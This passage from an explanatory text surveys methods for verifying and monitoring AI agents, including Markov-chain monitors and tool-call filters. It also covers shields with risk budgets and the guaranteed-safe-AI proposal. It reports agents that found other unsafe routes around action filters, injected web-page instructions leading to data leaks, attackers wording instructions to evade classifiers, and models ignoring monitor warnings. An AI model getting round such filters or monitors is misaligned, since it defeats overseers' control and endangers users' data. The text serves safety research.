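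The worst case is often obvious. If an agent has permission to delete a database, some policy deletes it immediately, so the largest failure probability over all policies is 1, which is a correct but useless bound. Withdrawing the permission helps because it removes the action from every policy. An agent limited to ten fixed tool calls with known effects can again be modelled as an ordinary MDP, but it can do much less.

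To keep the set of actions open-ended, researchers have verified individual policies, filtered the actions that a policy proposes, or described an agent's behaviour with a few abstract states.

### Verifying one trained policy

Once the policy π is fixed, the maximum disappears from the Bellman equation:

x(s) = Σₛ′ P(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′).

The program needs only the policy's action in each state the policy can reach. It starts in the initial state, queries the policy for an action, adds the possible next states and repeats. The policy can be a neural network of any size or design, since the program uses only its outputs. The tool COOL-MC does this for networks trained by reinforcement learning and passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm.

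Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extended COOL-MC to language models. Their program turns each state into a prompt and converts the reply into one of the listed actions, with a default if the reply makes no sense. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. The table gives the failure probabilities in three small tasks, with a network trained for each task as a baseline:

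| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the ice, Mistral's policy can reach only four states. The goal is at least six moves from the start, so the walker never gets there. The policy's 0 looks like the best result in that column, but the policy is safe in the same way as the robot that waits in the corridor forever.

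These models are small enough to run on one ordinary computer, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The method's running time is more informative. DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours on the ice task, which has 17 states, probably because it reasons at length before each answer. Even at one second per answer, a task with a million states would take about 12 days.

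The result applies to one specific combination of language model, prompt wording, program that reads the reply, and seeds, so changing any of them means starting again. The method also requires the policy to depend only on the present state. For an agent that remembers its conversation, the state would have to include the whole conversation. Every reply becomes one of a few listed actions, so the tasks don't involve an open-ended set of actions.

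*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) represents a language model's text output directly as a Markov chain, written in PRISM's language. Such chains grow quickly, since even five possible tokens at each step give nearly ten million different texts after ten tokens.

If the states are continuous, the program can't query the policy in every state. The framework in *Trainify* therefore divides the state space into cells and trains the network on the cells instead of the exact states, so the network picks one action for each cell. If verification fails, the framework uses the counterexample to divide the space more finely and retrains the network. The neural certificates described earlier also work for continuous states.

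### Filtering actions with a shield

A shield is a filter between a policy and the system it controls. A simple one works as follows:

1. Before the system runs, choose a fallback policy and compute an upper bound y(s) on its failure probability from each state s. A table or a barrier certificate can supply this bound.
2. When the main policy proposes an action a in state s, compute Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · y(s′). This bounds the failure probability if the system takes a now and follows the fallback policy afterwards.
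3. If the result is within the limit, allow a. Otherwise, take the fallback policy's action.

The shield evaluates only the proposed action, so it doesn't need a list of every possible action. It does need a prediction of what the proposed action will do and a fallback that is safe enough.

Suppose the delivery robot's limit is 0.0105 and its fallback is "always slow", which fails with probability 0.0040 from the corridor and 0.1036 from the edge. Going fast once and then following the fallback fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1036 = 0.01036, so the shield allows it. But the shield repeats this calculation every time the robot returns to the corridor, as if the robot will always go slow afterwards, so it allows the robot to go fast every time. A robot that always goes fast fails with probability 0.0110, which is above the limit.

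A risk budget fixes this. The robot starts with a budget of 0.0105, and the shield divides the budget among the possible next states. The average of the new budgets may not exceed the old one, each must be at least y(s), and "fallen" needs a budget of 1:

- If the robot goes fast, it needs no budget for docking, so the edge can have 0.0105/0.1 = 0.105.
- At the edge, the 0.1 chance of falling uses up 0.1 of this. The remaining 0.005 is for the return to the corridor, which has probability 0.9, so the corridor gets about 0.0056.
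- Back in the corridor, going fast would need 0.01036, so the shield blocks it. Going slow needs only 0.0040.

The budget is a non-negative supermartingale that reaches 1 if the robot falls. Ville's inequality therefore limits the probability of a fall to at most 0.0105, whatever actions the main policy proposes.

How much a shield slows the robot depends on how precisely it restricts actions. A robot that always goes fast takes 1.21 steps on average. With the budget it takes 1.28, because it has to go slow only after a visit to the edge. A shield that banned "fast" entirely would raise the average to 2.03.

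### Filters for tool calls

With a language-model agent, the hard part is predicting what an arbitrary tool call will do. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) addresses narrower questions, such as whether a call would send confidential data to an outsider. Each tool has a rule for how it handles such data. For example, copying a confidential file produces another confidential file, while a redaction tool removes the confidential parts but sometimes fails. Before each call, a filter computes an upper bound on the probability that the call breaks the security policy, given everything the agent has done so far, and blocks the call if the bound is too high.

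In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent is about to send an outside service a text based on two messages. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first contains protected information and 0.25 that the second does. A filter that tests each message against a threshold of 0.5 lets both through. The probability that at least one contains protected information is 0.59 if the two are independent, and it can be as high as 0.70 if they are not. Their filter uses the higher figure, which is an upper bound for any correlation, so it blocks the call.

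The exact bound requires a linear program whose size doubles with every added fact, so 30 facts require about a billion variables. The paper replaces it with a much smaller semidefinite program whose answer is never too low but may be too high. The replacement can therefore block harmless calls, but it never allows a call that the exact bound would block. On benchmarks for agents that use a command line, the paper reports a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods achieved.

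The failure rates of the tools come from tests, using the Clopper–Pearson limits described earlier. If a redaction tool makes no mistakes on 1,000 test documents, its failure probability is below 0.003 with 95 percent confidence. Over 100 calls, the bound on the probability of at least one failure rises to 0.3 if failures can be correlated in any way. The method also assumes that attackers cannot make the tools fail more often. This is a strong assumption, since an attacker who hides instructions in a web page may also word them to get past the classifier.

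Filters can also make agents much less useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and highlights one that used customer-service tasks. Even with 94 percent of unsafe actions blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues call for a replication. But the explanation is plausible, since a filter that judges one action at a time can't make the whole plan safe.

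### Learning a Markov chain from an agent's behaviour

Other researchers ignore what the agent writes and record only a few facts about the situation. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. They describe each moment by whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long, which gives at most eight abstract states. Their program counts how often the robot moves from each state to each other state in recorded runs, turns the counts into probabilities, and uses PRISM to compute the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the program either stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

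They tested the monitor in simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, learning each chain from 30 runs:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop if the predicted probability of safety is below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the model if it is below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warning is the best compromise here, but it provides no guarantee. At a threshold of 0.9, which corresponds to a permitted risk of 10 percent, 14.1 percent of the runs were still unsafe because the model could ignore the warning.

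Wang, Poskitt and colleagues measured false alarms on a self-driving system that does not use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms, but it predicted a collision in one scenario only 0.34 seconds ahead and a traffic violation in another only 0.01 seconds ahead. With a threshold of 0.7, it gave these warnings 24 and 15 seconds ahead, but its false-alarm rate on safe runs was 100 percent.

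Thirty runs are also far too few for a proven bound. The researchers calculate that estimating the probability in the household tasks to within 0.1 at 95 percent confidence takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs. To avoid estimates of zero, they add 1 to the count of every physically possible transition. If a state has four possible successors and none of 30 visits led to the unsafe one, the estimated probability of reaching it is 1/34, or about 0.03. The data alone are consistent with any probability up to 0.095 at 95 percent confidence.

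Choosing the abstract states by hand is slow, and a change to the agent can make them obsolete. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presented a monitor of this kind that uses hand-written states to model an agent while it runs. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) learns the states instead. It builds a decision tree from questions such as "has the agent written any files?", choosing the questions that best predict which tool the agent will call next. Each leaf becomes a state of an MDP, each type of tool becomes an action, and Storm analyses the resulting model.

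They tested it on 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal sequences of randomly generated file operations. The program detected abnormally long or short sequences and unusual mixes of reading and writing, but it also raised many false alarms about the mix. They suspect that some states combine too many situations, and they have not yet built the step that would split them.

The numbers are unsuitable as safety bounds for two reasons. The program computes the *smallest* failure probability over all choices of tool, which is the risk if the agent always chooses well. It also treats any transition not yet observed as impossible, so it assigns a probability of 0 to any kind of failure that has never happened.

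*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds two tests of whether a Markov chain fits the recorded runs. The first compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success. The second checks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state is known. In 15 simulated data sets where it did help, the first test detected no problem, while the second rejected the chain every time. A chain can therefore predict the number of steps to success well and still be wrong about how the agent behaves.

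On simulated Markov chain runs that the program had not used for fitting, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. The program can evidently recover a Markov chain when the runs come from one, but these tests don't show whether real agents behave like Markov chains. The same tests on recorded runs from standard agent benchmarks are still to come.

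### What a few abstract states leave out

The abstraction may merge a harmless situation with a dangerous one. Suppose a state called "about to write a file" covers both test files and customer records, and one write in a thousand in the recorded runs damaged customer records. The chain gives such damage a probability of 0.001, which is an average over the tasks that happened to be recorded. If the next user asks the agent to tidy up the customer database, the true probability could be close to 1. The grids described earlier avoid this problem by taking the lowest and highest probabilities over every point in a cell, but that requires an equation for the system, and no such equation exists for an agent that writes text.

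The agent's behaviour may also depend on its history. Suppose that in 1 percent of runs the agent has read a web page with hidden instructions, and its next email then leaks data with probability 0.9. In all other runs it never leaks anything. A chain with the single state "about to send an email" gives a leak probability of 0.009 in every run. A monitor that intervenes at 0.1 would therefore never intervene, even in the runs where the risk is 0.9. Recording in the state whether the agent has read an outside page would help, just as adding the temperature helped with the motor in the first section, but somebody has to know that this matters. The test in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* checks only one state further back, so it can miss an influence from much earlier in the run.

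A new version of the language model can change every probability at once. An MDP like the one Koohestani and colleagues build is a little more robust than a chain, because it leaves the choice of tool open. A bound over all choices of tool would still hold after an update that changes which tools the agent prefers, but not after one that changes what it writes into the calls. The monitor's warnings can also make the probabilities wrong. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned their chains before the monitor was in use, so the chains don't capture how the agent behaves after a warning.

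These models are still useful as alarms, and the household results show fewer unsafe runs. But none of the models yet gives a proven upper limit on an agent's failure probability.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that powerful AI systems need such proven limits. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in May 2024. Alessandro Abate, one of the colleagues, also worked on several of the certificates described earlier. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. These play the same roles as the model, the unsafe set and the certificate in earlier sections, and the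 proof can be a bound on a probability. They argue that testing is not enough for very capable systems because it covers only the situations that testers think of.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the idea through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began under Dalrymple's direction. Its initial aim was to build a "gatekeeper" that checks actions proposed by other AI systems, with applications such as managing energy networks.

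Another co-author, Yoshua Bengio, has worked on a filter for cases where the right world model is unknown. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which he and colleagues published in August 2024, derives bounds by searching for a world model that is both plausible given the data and pessimistic about the proposed action. The filter can reject the action if this model gives too high a probability of harm. This is similar to letting "nature" choose the probabilities in a robust MDP, except that the choice is between whole theories of the world rather than between values in an interval. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build an AI system that could act as such a filter.

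Critics have mostly attacked the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, published in August 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to models and not to the physical world, and that the most worrying threats involve systems far too complicated to model well. Proving that a DNA synthesiser never makes anything harmful, for example, would require a model of how every possible sequence affects the human body. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to this and other criticisms in January 2025. Part of the answer is that the guarantee was always relative to a world model, which can be conservative about whatever it leaves uncertain and need only cover a limited application. This is a good defence for a gatekeeper on an energy network, but it does little for a general-purpose agent.

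The specification is also hard to write. For the delivery robot it is a single state, but for an assistant it has to define harm. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25 to 34 percent of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Newer models may well do better, but even a valid proof about a mistranslated requirement doesn't show that the system meets the intended one.

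Finding proofs now looks easier than checking the world model. Language models already propose certificates and write Lean proofs, as in the experiments of Cao and colleagues, and a checker can reject the invalid ones. No program can check a world model in the same way, because checking it requires measurements of the world. Engineers can list an energy network's switches and measure how often its lines fail. But a world model for an assistant that can email anyone would have to predict what people do after reading its emails.
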